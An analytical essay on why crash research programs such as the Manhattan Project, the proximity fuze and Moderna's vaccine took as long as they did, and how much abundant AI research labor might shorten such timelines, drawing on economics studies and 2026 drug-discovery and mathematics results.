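Even when work can be divided, newcomers have to learn it, and the people best able to teach them are usually the ones already doing it. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, stated an extreme version of this in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called the rule an outrageous oversimplification, but it became known as Brooks's law.

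In one of his examples, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If they misjudged only that part, nine person-months remain, and the three would finish at the end of month five, a month late. Their manager therefore adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months that month. The remaining seven take five people 1.4 months, and the project finishes after 4.4 months.

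On these figures the extra people save about 18 days but still miss the deadline, and they raise the total labor from 15 person-months to 18. Brooks's law holds only because dividing the job among five people also wastes some of the work already done and lengthens the testing. If the extra work exceeds three person-months, the project finishes later than it would have with the original team. The law is therefore most likely to hold when a manager adds people near the end, to work that is hard to divide. A program that hires early has more time to make up the time lost to training.

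Larger teams also spend more time communicating. Among *n* people there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, which means three pairs in a team of three, 45 in a team of ten and 4,950 in a team of 100. Suppose that each person has to spend 1% of working time on each colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1 undisturbed ones, and 50 do the work of 25.5. That is about the maximum. Beyond it each new member takes more of the others' time than he or she contributes, until 100 people together accomplish as much as one person working alone.

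If everyone in a laboratory of 100 people talks to everyone else, there are 4,950 links between them. A sensible manager would divide them into groups. With ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talking across groups, the number of links falls to 495. The Radiation Laboratory could grow so large because its staff worked on many different radar systems. But this kind of division reduces communication only where the groups don't need to know much about each other's work. The penicillin chemists needed to know what others had learned about the molecule, and wartime secrecy and their separation by the Atlantic made that harder.

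### Duplication and changes of field

Some of the people a program adds will repeat what others are already doing. The paper *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, so separate teams will often think of the same ones. Merck and Oxford, for example, made their traces of penicillin by nearly the same reaction. Doubling the number of teams therefore less than doubles the number of ideas they try, though the repetition is not always wasteful, since a second team can catch an error such as the German mismeasurement of graphite.

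A crash program also has to recruit from other fields, because its own rarely has enough specialists. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how much such moves reduce a paper's chance of being highly cited. For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in earlier work. A paper that cited the same journals in the same proportions scored 0, and one with no overlap scored 1. They then checked how often papers with each score were among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

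Among papers from 2020, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5%, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The team found a similar penalty in patents, and it had grown over five decades.

People who change fields may differ from those who stay, for example because their earlier research was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at outside events that pushed or pulled researchers into new work. One was the retraction of a paper a scientist had relied on. Another was the pandemic, when scientists from many fields began to study COVID-19. Papers on COVID-19 attracted more citations than others, but even among these papers, authors who had moved further from their earlier work had less impact.

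*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the study, praises its data but argues that it pays too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. It also questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. For crash programs, the larger problem is that citations don't measure time saved. A physicist who spent 2020 keeping a hospital's testing laboratory running may have been useful without publishing anything notable.

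The wartime record is also more encouraging than the citation figures. Many of the physicists at the Radiation Laboratory had never worked on radar, and R. D. Mindlin went from studying a collapsed bridge to working on the inside of vacuum tubes, but they joined groups that already included specialists. The OSRD had chosen MIT partly because a few of its scientists had experience with microwaves. A newcomer who brings a missing skill to such a group is better placed than one who has to learn the whole field alone, as many scientists probably did in 2020.

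### The price of a shorter schedule

Economists began to study the cost of speed in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly using weapons programs. Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer examined twelve of them for a 1962 book on weapons acquisition. On average, these programs cost 3.2 times the original estimate but took only 1.36 times as long as planned. Peck and Scherer attributed this to the armed forces caring more about time than money, so when a program ran into trouble, its managers spent more to protect the schedule. The Manhattan Project had also overrun its cost forecasts by much more than its schedule forecasts.

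In his 1966 paper, Scherer showed that under a variety of assumptions the expected cost of a project rises at an increasing rate as its expected time falls. His example of ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, can illustrate this if we assume the team never runs out of new approaches. The team tries a fixed number at once for one period, and if all fail, it tries the same number of new ones.

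| Approaches run at once | Expected periods | Expected number of approaches paid for | Extra approaches paid for per period saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 10 |

The first step, from one approach to two, saves more than two periods at very little cost. The last step, from five to ten, saves about a third of a period, at 40 times the first step's cost per period saved. Additional speed may therefore be much cheaper for a program that has never tried parallel work than for one that already runs many approaches.

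Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the same trade-off in 29 new industrial products. They measured it as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises for each 1% cut in time. If the elasticity stays at 2, finishing 10% sooner raises the cost by 23%, and finishing in half the time quadruples it. A later study, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated elasticities for 20 projects that built factories abroad with US technology. The elasticities were higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. Saving time therefore raised costs most in the kind of project that crash programs usually undertake.

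Other economists have asked how much more research a larger staff produces. They often write output as *R*<sup>λ</sup>, where *R* is the number of researchers or the amount spent on them. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is less than 1, they produce less than twice as much because they partly get in each other's way. In 1993 Samuel Kortum reported that estimates of λ based on patents ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. Ten times the research effort produces about four times as many patents if λ is 0.6, but only about a quarter more if it is 0.1.

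These figures probably overstate how hard it is to speed up a single project, since patents are a very crude measure of invention and companies patent only some of what they learn. The figures also describe ordinary growth in research, where the newest projects may be the least promising, rather than a government moving its best scientists to an urgent problem. Still, they suggest that planners should not expect ten times the staff to finish in a tenth of the time.

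Problems in a field may also get harder as researchers solve the easier ones. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density still doubled about every two years, so the industry had used most of its extra researchers to keep up its old pace.

### When more approaches stop helping

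A simple model combines the benefit of parallel approaches with the waits that no one can shorten. Suppose every approach begins with a fixed wait *F*, such as the time needed to build a test plant or breed animals. The additional time until it succeeds is exponentially distributed with an average of *M* years, which means that an approach that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in each following month.

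The chance that one approach has still not succeeded *t* years after the wait is e<sup>−*t*/*M*</sup>. If *k* approaches are independent, the chance that none has succeeded is that number multiplied by itself *k* times, or e<sup>−*kt*/*M*</sup>. This is the formula for a single approach with a mean of *M*/*k*, so the first success comes on average after

*F* + *M*/*k*.

The table below gives the results for a fixed wait of two years and a mean of six. The cost column assumes the program pays for every approach until the first one succeeds.

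| Independent approaches | Average years to first success | Average cost in approach-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 126 |

Running three approaches at once halves the time and costs one and a half times as much. Running sixty still takes slightly more than two years, and no number of approaches can take less than two years, whether people or AI systems do the work. All the extra cost comes from repeating the fixed wait for each approach, since the average cost is *kF* + *M*. Without the fixed wait, any number of approaches would cost the same on average as one, and General Schriever would have been nearly right that the fastest way is also the cheapest.

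The model favors parallel work because it assumes that the time an approach takes is very unpredictable. If each approach were certain to take between five and seven years after the wait, with every length equally likely, the first of three would still take 5.5 years on average, only half a year less than one alone. This agrees with Nelson's condition that uncertainty should be considerable. It also explains why a government would not build three identical power stations to get one sooner.

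A program does not have to fund every approach to the end. Nelson's argument for parallel work rested partly on early tests that remove much of the uncertainty before the expensive stage. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* used real projects and a computer simulation to study the manager's decision about when to drop the weaker approaches. It found that managers could collect the data they needed to decide, and suggested that ignoring such data was costly. Section T had dropped its sound and light fuzes in this way.

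The gain is also smaller if the approaches share a cause of delay. Suppose that three of the six uncertain years in the example are spent waiting for one discovery that every approach needs, such as the structure of penicillin. If extra teams do not bring that discovery forward, the average time with *k* approaches becomes 2 + 3 + 3/*k* years. One approach still takes eight years, but three take six instead of four, and the average never falls below five however many are tried. Vaccines that share a technology can similarly be delayed by the same problem.

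In that situation a program would do better to put some of its extra people on the shared obstacle. For penicillin, this would have meant more effort on finding the molecule's structure and less on trying to synthesize it before the structure was known. X-ray work needed good crystals and lengthy calculation, so extra staff might have sped up some of it. But the chemists could not know in 1943 how long finding the structure would take, and a lucky guess might have made waiting unnecessary.

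### What remained after the war

The researchers a crash program hires may have their largest effect after it ends. Gross and Sampat credit the OSRD with creating the template for federal research contracts and the foundation for postwar science policy. Their research also indicates that the OSRD changed the direction of American invention and started the growth of technology hubs around the country. Two laboratories that did its work, APL and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, still exist.

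Some of that growth might have happened without wartime contracts. The OSRD chose the strongest institutions, and ten states received about 90% of its spending. Places that were already good at research in 1940 would probably have done well in the following decades anyway. The war also drew medical researchers away from peacetime problems, which delayed an unknown number of discoveries.

The failed effort to synthesize penicillin also had lasting effects. Gross and Sampat cite Swann's view that the knowledge it produced "paved the way" for important drugs of the 1950s. An intermediate compound in Sheehan's synthesis was the core of the penicillin molecule, and Sheehan saw that chemists could make penicillins that worked against resistant bacteria by attaching new side chains to it. His method was impractical for factories, so manufacturers obtained the core by fermentation and added the side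 chains chemically. MIT eventually earned almost $30 million from the patent.

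## What abundant AI research labor would have changed in these cases

A thousand wartime chemists failed to produce useful amounts of synthetic penicillin, mainly because they did not know the molecule's structure. AI systems that did expert research quickly and cheaply would add far more cognitive labor than any crash program ever hired. One way to estimate how much that labor would have helped earlier programs is to subtract from their timelines the time people spent thinking.

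### Where the time went

The table breaks down the time four programs took by kind. Moderna's stages ran one after another and add up to its total of 343 days, while many stages of the bomb and fuze programs overlapped.

| Kind of time | COVID-19 vaccine (Moderna) | US atomic bomb | Proximity fuze | HIV vaccine | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 days of design, plus some analysis between trials | Mostly during construction | Part of each two-day test cycle | Unknown | Earlier research, more experts |
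| Experiments | 63 days of preparation, 133 of early trials | 12 months of intensive implosion work | Most of the first 17 months | Decades | Overlapping trials, quick substitute tests |
| Building | During the trials | 22 months from first chain reaction to Hanford's reactor | Much of the last 11 months | Not yet the limit | Starting before results were in |
| Fixed waits | 42 days for doses and immunity, 69 for infections | Up to 3 months for uranium in the reactor | Minutes per shell | About 2 years per trial in the earlier example | More participants, more infections |
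| Decisions | 33 days, including safety follow-up | Part of the 44 months before Groves | As little as a week per project | Unknown | Early review, officials with full authority |

Thinking accounts for little of the time in the table, partly because managers scheduled it alongside other work and partly because the start dates leave out earlier research, such as the work on mRNA and the MERS virus.

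### Four programs with instant thinking

The estimates below assume that, from the first day of each program, reading, calculation, design and analysis took no time and were done as well as the best experts of the day could do them. Laboratory work, construction and deliveries still took as long as they did. The low estimates remove only the time when other work was clearly held up by those thinking tasks. The high estimates also assume that better thinking made some experiments unnecessary or persuaded officials sooner.

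For Moderna, the low estimate is the three days of design. The high estimate is 42 days, which adds the three weeks one Warp Speed company took to review Phase II data and the 18 days the FDA took to review Moderna's application, since reading an application is also cognitive labor. Even 42 days is probably too high, because the manufacturing data might not have been ready and a trial that began three weeks sooner would still have needed the autumn surge in infections.

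A faster implosion design would have saved about two months on the bomb, because plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May 1945. The high estimate comes from the plutonium plant, where DuPont began building the reactor six to ten months after receiving its order. If DuPont had had complete drawings on the first day, construction might have begun up to ten months sooner, though preparing the site and finding workers would still have taken some of that time.

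Better thinking might have saved more time before Groves's appointment. The full commitment came 14 months after the British MAUD report. If an equally convincing analysis had existed in January 1939 and officials had again taken 14 months, the main program would have begun 30 months earlier. This assumption is extreme, because the analysis depended on measurements that nobody had made by January 1939, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium.

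The fuze estimates are rougher because Porter's account does not separate thinking from other work in the two-day test cycle. If thinking took a quarter of a day, removing it would have saved about two of the 17 months of research. If better calculations had also made half the test versions unnecessary, research would have taken about eight months less. Faster design of the safety devices might have saved another two months.

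| Program | Actual time | With instant thinking | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna, sequence to authorization | 343 days | 301–340 days | 1.01–1.14 |
| US bomb, Groves's appointment to test | 34 months | 24–32 months | 1.1–1.4 |
| US bomb, January 1939 to test | 78 months | 38–76 months | 1.0–2.1 |
| Proximity fuze, start to combat | 28 months | 18–26 months | 1.1–1.6 |
| HIV vaccine | Over 40 years, none yet | About 5 years, or still none | Unknown |

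The HIV vaccine needs a different calculation because there is no finished schedule to shorten. Suppose each attempt takes four years, two for preparation and early trials and two for infections to accumulate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, researchers making one at a time would need 40 years on average. If better thinking raised the chance to 30%, the average would fall to about 13 years. Trying five independent vaccines at once, each with that 30% chance, would reduce it to about five years. But all five might depend on the same missing knowledge about the immune system, in which case they might all fail.

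### What the cases cannot measure

Crash programs increased funding and facilities far more than cognitive labor, so they do not show what a hundredfold increase in cognitive labor would do. The US government spent about 120 times as much on the bomb after September 1942 as before, but Ord doubts that any country could have gained many more elite scientists at any price. The Radiation Laboratory's staff did grow about 200-fold, from 20 people to nearly 4,000, but many came from other research, and the laboratory used its larger staff to develop more than 100 systems rather than to finish one system sooner.

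As a rough comparison, the patent studies that Kortum reviewed imply that a hundred times the research effort would produce only 1.6 to 16 times as many patents. But those studies covered much smaller increases in effort, and companies had to hire and train people to achieve them. Copies of an AI model would not need separate training and would not leave another laboratory short of staff.

AI researchers might, however, all make the same mistake. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, warns that agreement among AI models is weak evidence if they share training data and ways of failing. A thousand copies of one model may amount to only a few independent approaches. If every copy had accepted the German measurement of graphite, adding more copies would not have corrected it.

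Nobody has yet observed a hundredfold rise in labor at a working research organization. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent labor for every human workday. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, that is about a fourfold rise in labor.

These cases may also understate the value of thinking, because governments tend to start crash programs when much of the science is ready. AI might save more time in the years before such a program, or on diseases like cancer where researchers still lack basic knowledge.

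### Replacing experiments with thought

If AI becomes much better at research than people are, the experts of the time are too low a standard for what it could have done. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It accepts that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but argues that they could replace many experiments, speed up others and combine several into one. The crash programs contain examples of most of these methods.

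Sometimes researchers already have the evidence they need to correct an error. Soviet physicists could have seen without a new experiment that a reactor could run on natural uranium, if they had had a reason to reconsider their calculations. In 1940 a British researcher wrote that serum seemed the only possible source of the jaundice that later spread through the US Army. An AI system with time to reread every report and reconsider every rejected option might have caught both errors.

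A quick test can also replace a slow one, as when Section T used a centrifuge instead of a gun. If individual quick tests are unreliable, researchers can run many in parallel and combine the results. They can also test several things at once and accept data that are harder to interpret, which is worthwhile when they have more capacity for analysis than for experiments.

Engineers can sometimes skip a test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which had one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. DuPont's spare fuel channels at Hanford served a similar purpose. Los Alamos could have worked on implosion at full strength from 1943 instead of waiting to learn whether the simpler plutonium bomb would fail. It did not have enough physicists to do this, but AI could have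 done the work of the additional physicists it needed.

The supplement's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early, a speedup of only about 15%, and $300 million under budget. But researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment, and at that pace the whole project would have taken less than four years. Working on the bottleneck eventually made the experiments several times faster, but only after about a decade.

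DeBardeleben counters that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Wheeler explained the Hanford stall within days, but only after seeing how the reactor's power fell.

Physics is also a favorable subject for this argument. Eclipse observations confirmed general relativity only in 1919, years after it was proposed, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it already explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it sooner. Medicine has few theories that precise. WHO's advisers, for example, could not tell from antibody results whether Ervebo would prevent Bundibugyo virus disease. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a better reasoner could learn from the data biologists already have, which nobody knows yet.

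### A century of progress in a decade

Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also expect about a century of technological progress in a decade.

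These forecasts concern whole fields, so the modest speedups in the reruns do not refute them. If AI allows ten times as many good projects to run at once, a field can advance much faster even though each project takes nearly as long as before.

In a December 2026 article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review rejected Amodei's timetable, calling it impossible to cure humanity's ills within a decade. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which the magazine said an algorithm cannot skip.

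When testing takes seven years, companies can test many new drugs at the same time within a decade, but they have little time to test drugs that build on the results. If a century of medical progress needs ten rounds of human testing, each depending on the last, it will take 70 years at the present pace, however many drugs each round includes. To fit ten rounds into a decade, each must take a year. If only two rounds are needed, each can take five years.

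Pfizer and BioNTech took 336 days from the genetic sequence to authorization, so a one-year round is possible for at least one kind of product. But their vaccine was highly effective, infections were common and the government had guaranteed a large order. A drug that slows Alzheimer's disease would take longer to test even with the same support, because the disease progresses slowly. AI could help by finding drugs with much larger effects, which need smaller and shorter trials.

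### Rules and institutions

Yudkowsky holds that the delay in getting vaccines was mostly bureaucratic, and Moderna's schedule supports this view. A challenge trial that began with the company's first injection could have produced a result by 11 May 2020, 122 days after scientists posted the virus's sequence. By that estimate, rules and choices about evidence account for up to 221 of the 343 days, or almost two thirds.

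The calculation assumes that researchers had the virus ready for deliberate infection by then and that regulators would have accepted far less safety data. It also counts time the trials spent collecting evidence as bureaucratic.

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. Project NextGen fits their argument well, since more than three years passed between India's authorization of one nasal vaccine and a small US safety trial.

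Warp Speed is the best counterexample, since some of the same agencies cut reviews from a year to three weeks. Yudkowsky could conclude that institutions can remove most delays when they choose to. Kapoor and his colleagues could reply that the agencies chose to only because of a pandemic, and that a large supply of AI-designed drugs might not create the same urgency.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, expects four things to be scarce once reasoning is abundant: the capacity to select a few proposals from a great many, access to instruments and materials, validation of results, and institutions willing to act on them. Particle accelerators have limited beam time and telescopes have limited observing time, however many hypotheses there are to test.

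Capable AI should also make selection and validation easier, since both involve reasoning. DeBardeleben accepts this objection but thinks measurements and authority would still be scarce. AI cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken, and authority has to come from an institution that people can hold responsible. The shortage of authority is partly a matter of choice, because a society could give AI systems more of it, though it would then have to decide who answers for their mistakes.

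### Estimates for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected published measurements of how much AI speeds up research tasks. They estimate that AI currently makes these tasks about twice as fast, and suggest that future systems might do cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

The largest measured speedups come from single tasks. One system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Industry reports show a speedup of only 1.3 to 2 times for the whole period from first research to the start of animal safety studies, because that period includes laboratory work and waiting.

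If both ceilings applied and nothing else took any time, a project split equally between thinking and laboratory work would go 40 times faster. The team's 36-month example, which includes a three-month biological wait, would speed up only ten times.

The eight senior biomedical researchers the team consulted were skeptical that AI could greatly accelerate the design or execution of experiments. They thought large gains were plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight saw the time scientists need to adopt new tools as a critical bottleneck.

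The eight people's doubts about experiment design conflict with the hundredfold ceiling, since Hebenstreit and colleagues class design as a cognitive task. An AI system might write a protocol in minutes but lack practical knowledge, such as that a certain cell line tends to die in a certain laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that bomb designers depended on such knowledge. Eight people are a small sample, though, and they gave their views before the results of 2026.

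### Drug development in 2026

The strongest results of 2026 come from work done before human trials. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets, a task that had historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects, so a laboratory would need to test three to five designs instead of seven to ten to find a good one.

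Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) describes the company's work with six drug developers. Long Yue's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, a Chinese news summary of the report, gives figures for several of the developers.

| Developer | What Claude did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence Labs | Produced about 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy in a month | Early screening found 23 that worked |
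| BigHat Biosciences | Helped reanalyze data and change the plan partway through ten weeks of tests | Best of about 1,010 variants bound more than ten times as strongly |
| Enveda | Checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Human review time fell from over 25 hours to under 3 |
| Enveda | Drafted a regulatory document in 4 hours | People usually need about 3 months |

The BigHat result is closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because better analysis changed which experiments the team ran. The tests still took ten weeks. Enveda's saving of almost three months would bring a drug forward by that much only if nothing else was delaying it.

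Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, which its founder, Cody Tranbarger, ran alone. He used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took a treatment for a rare childhood muscle disease from idea to mouse experiments in less than 18 months. Human trials could not start before the end of 2028. If they took the usual seven years, they would end around the end of 2035, though trials for rare diseases can be shorter.

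The chief executive of Novartis estimates that AI could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. If human testing takes seven of the 12 years, nearly all the saving could come from the other five. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that cut the comparable early stage for a lung disease drug from at least five or six years to 18 months.

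In the Novartis estimate, the success rate also doubles from 8% to 16%. Companies would then need about six candidates for each approved drug instead of twelve or thirteen. That would produce twice as many drugs from the same number of trials without making any one trial shorter.

#### Results in human trials

AI has had less effect on clinical trials. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI-derived drugs still often fail in Phase II, where companies first have to show that a drug works in patients. As of October 2026, none had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether AI discovered it.

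The lack of approvals is weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026. A drug approved this year after seven years of human testing would have entered trials in 2019, so its designers could not have used current models. The Phase II failures are better evidence of the general difficulty, because a molecule can bind perfectly to its target and still not help if the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought.

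Some companies are trying to predict such failures. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) describes simulations that take a month or less. The start-up BioinvestGPT predicted in July that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would show no significant benefit, and a late-stage trial then missed its goal. Five of the company's six predictions were correct, but coin tosses would do that well about one time in nine, so six predictions are too few to establish much.

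Accurate predictions of which drugs will succeed would save companies a great deal of money and let them start other trials sooner, but each trial would take as long as before. The FDA's typical figures, which AIAIAI.FYI quotes, imply that only about nine of every 100 drugs entering Phase II get through Phase III. If a simulation correctly identified five-sixths of those nine and five-sixths of the other 91, companies could test about 23 drugs instead of 100 and still find seven or eight of the nine that work.

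Running a trial takes a lot of work that simulations do not remove. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory writing but not with setting up hundreds of sites and enrolling patients. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry*, Marc Raynaud and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment in a September review, though they say the tools still need validation.

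Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, said the company already uses AI "for everything", including summarizing safety reports from 140 countries. The company aims to get twice as many good candidates through the final stages of testing. Boshoff described progress with AI as gradual (Newsroom America).

### Mathematics without laboratories

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when AI can do every step on a computer. A system can propose a proof, check it and use the result in its next attempt without waiting for laboratory experiments. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

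A longer comparison comes from a public table that mathematicians use to track the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of two limits, one on the connections at each point and one on the number of steps between points. Contributors replaced records 192 times between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. This increase in the pace of new records coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, though its exact size is uncertain because older reporting is incomplete.

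These results are the best available evidence that much more cognitive labor can speed up discovery enormously. They also make it less likely that poor reasoning is the main reason AI-designed drugs remain in trials. Even in mathematics, people have to review the new results and connect them to the rest of the subject. DeBardeleben expects this work to become the bottleneck as computers produce proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

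Parts of the crash programs were much like mathematics. John von Neumann's work on implosion and R. D. Mindlin's calculations for vacuum tubes needed no factory, and AI might have done both almost immediately. The engineers would still have had to detonate explosives and fire shells to check the calculations.

### Separate tools and AI that runs a program

Narrow tools would be enough for many of the gains in the reruns. A good design tool could have replaced Moderna's three days of work, and an engineering simulator could have saved Section T some test firings. Other tools could check documents, forecast where infections will rise or predict which drugs will fail. People would decide when to use each tool and what to do with its output.

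Hebenstreit and colleagues' protein-engineering project shows how much time can be lost between such steps. With AI and automated testing, the project took six months, including shipping delays, instead of six to twelve. The team thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Most of the possible time savings would therefore come from reducing delays between steps.

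AI that ran a whole program could pursue this second kind of gain. It could order materials before a design was final, move work around a delay, and notice when one laboratory's result affected another's plans. Tranbarger's work with 11 laboratories is a small, early example, with a person still in charge. Such a system could also have run a second team on the gas centrifuge in 1941 without taking physicists from other work, although it would have needed machines and technicians for the experiments.

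An AI system that read every report and told everyone concerned might have prevented some wartime delays. It would have given American scientists the British findings that Briggs kept locked in his safe. But Roosevelt had heard those findings by October 1941 and still held back approval for production, so better information would have removed only part of the delay.

To save the most time, an AI system would also need authority to act. Groves could commit the government to a plutonium plant the day before the first chain reaction, but few companies or governments would now let an AI system make a decision that large. Smaller approvals can also add up. Section T could run about 180 successive tests in a year. If a person took one day to approve each test, a program with that many would spend half a year waiting for permission.
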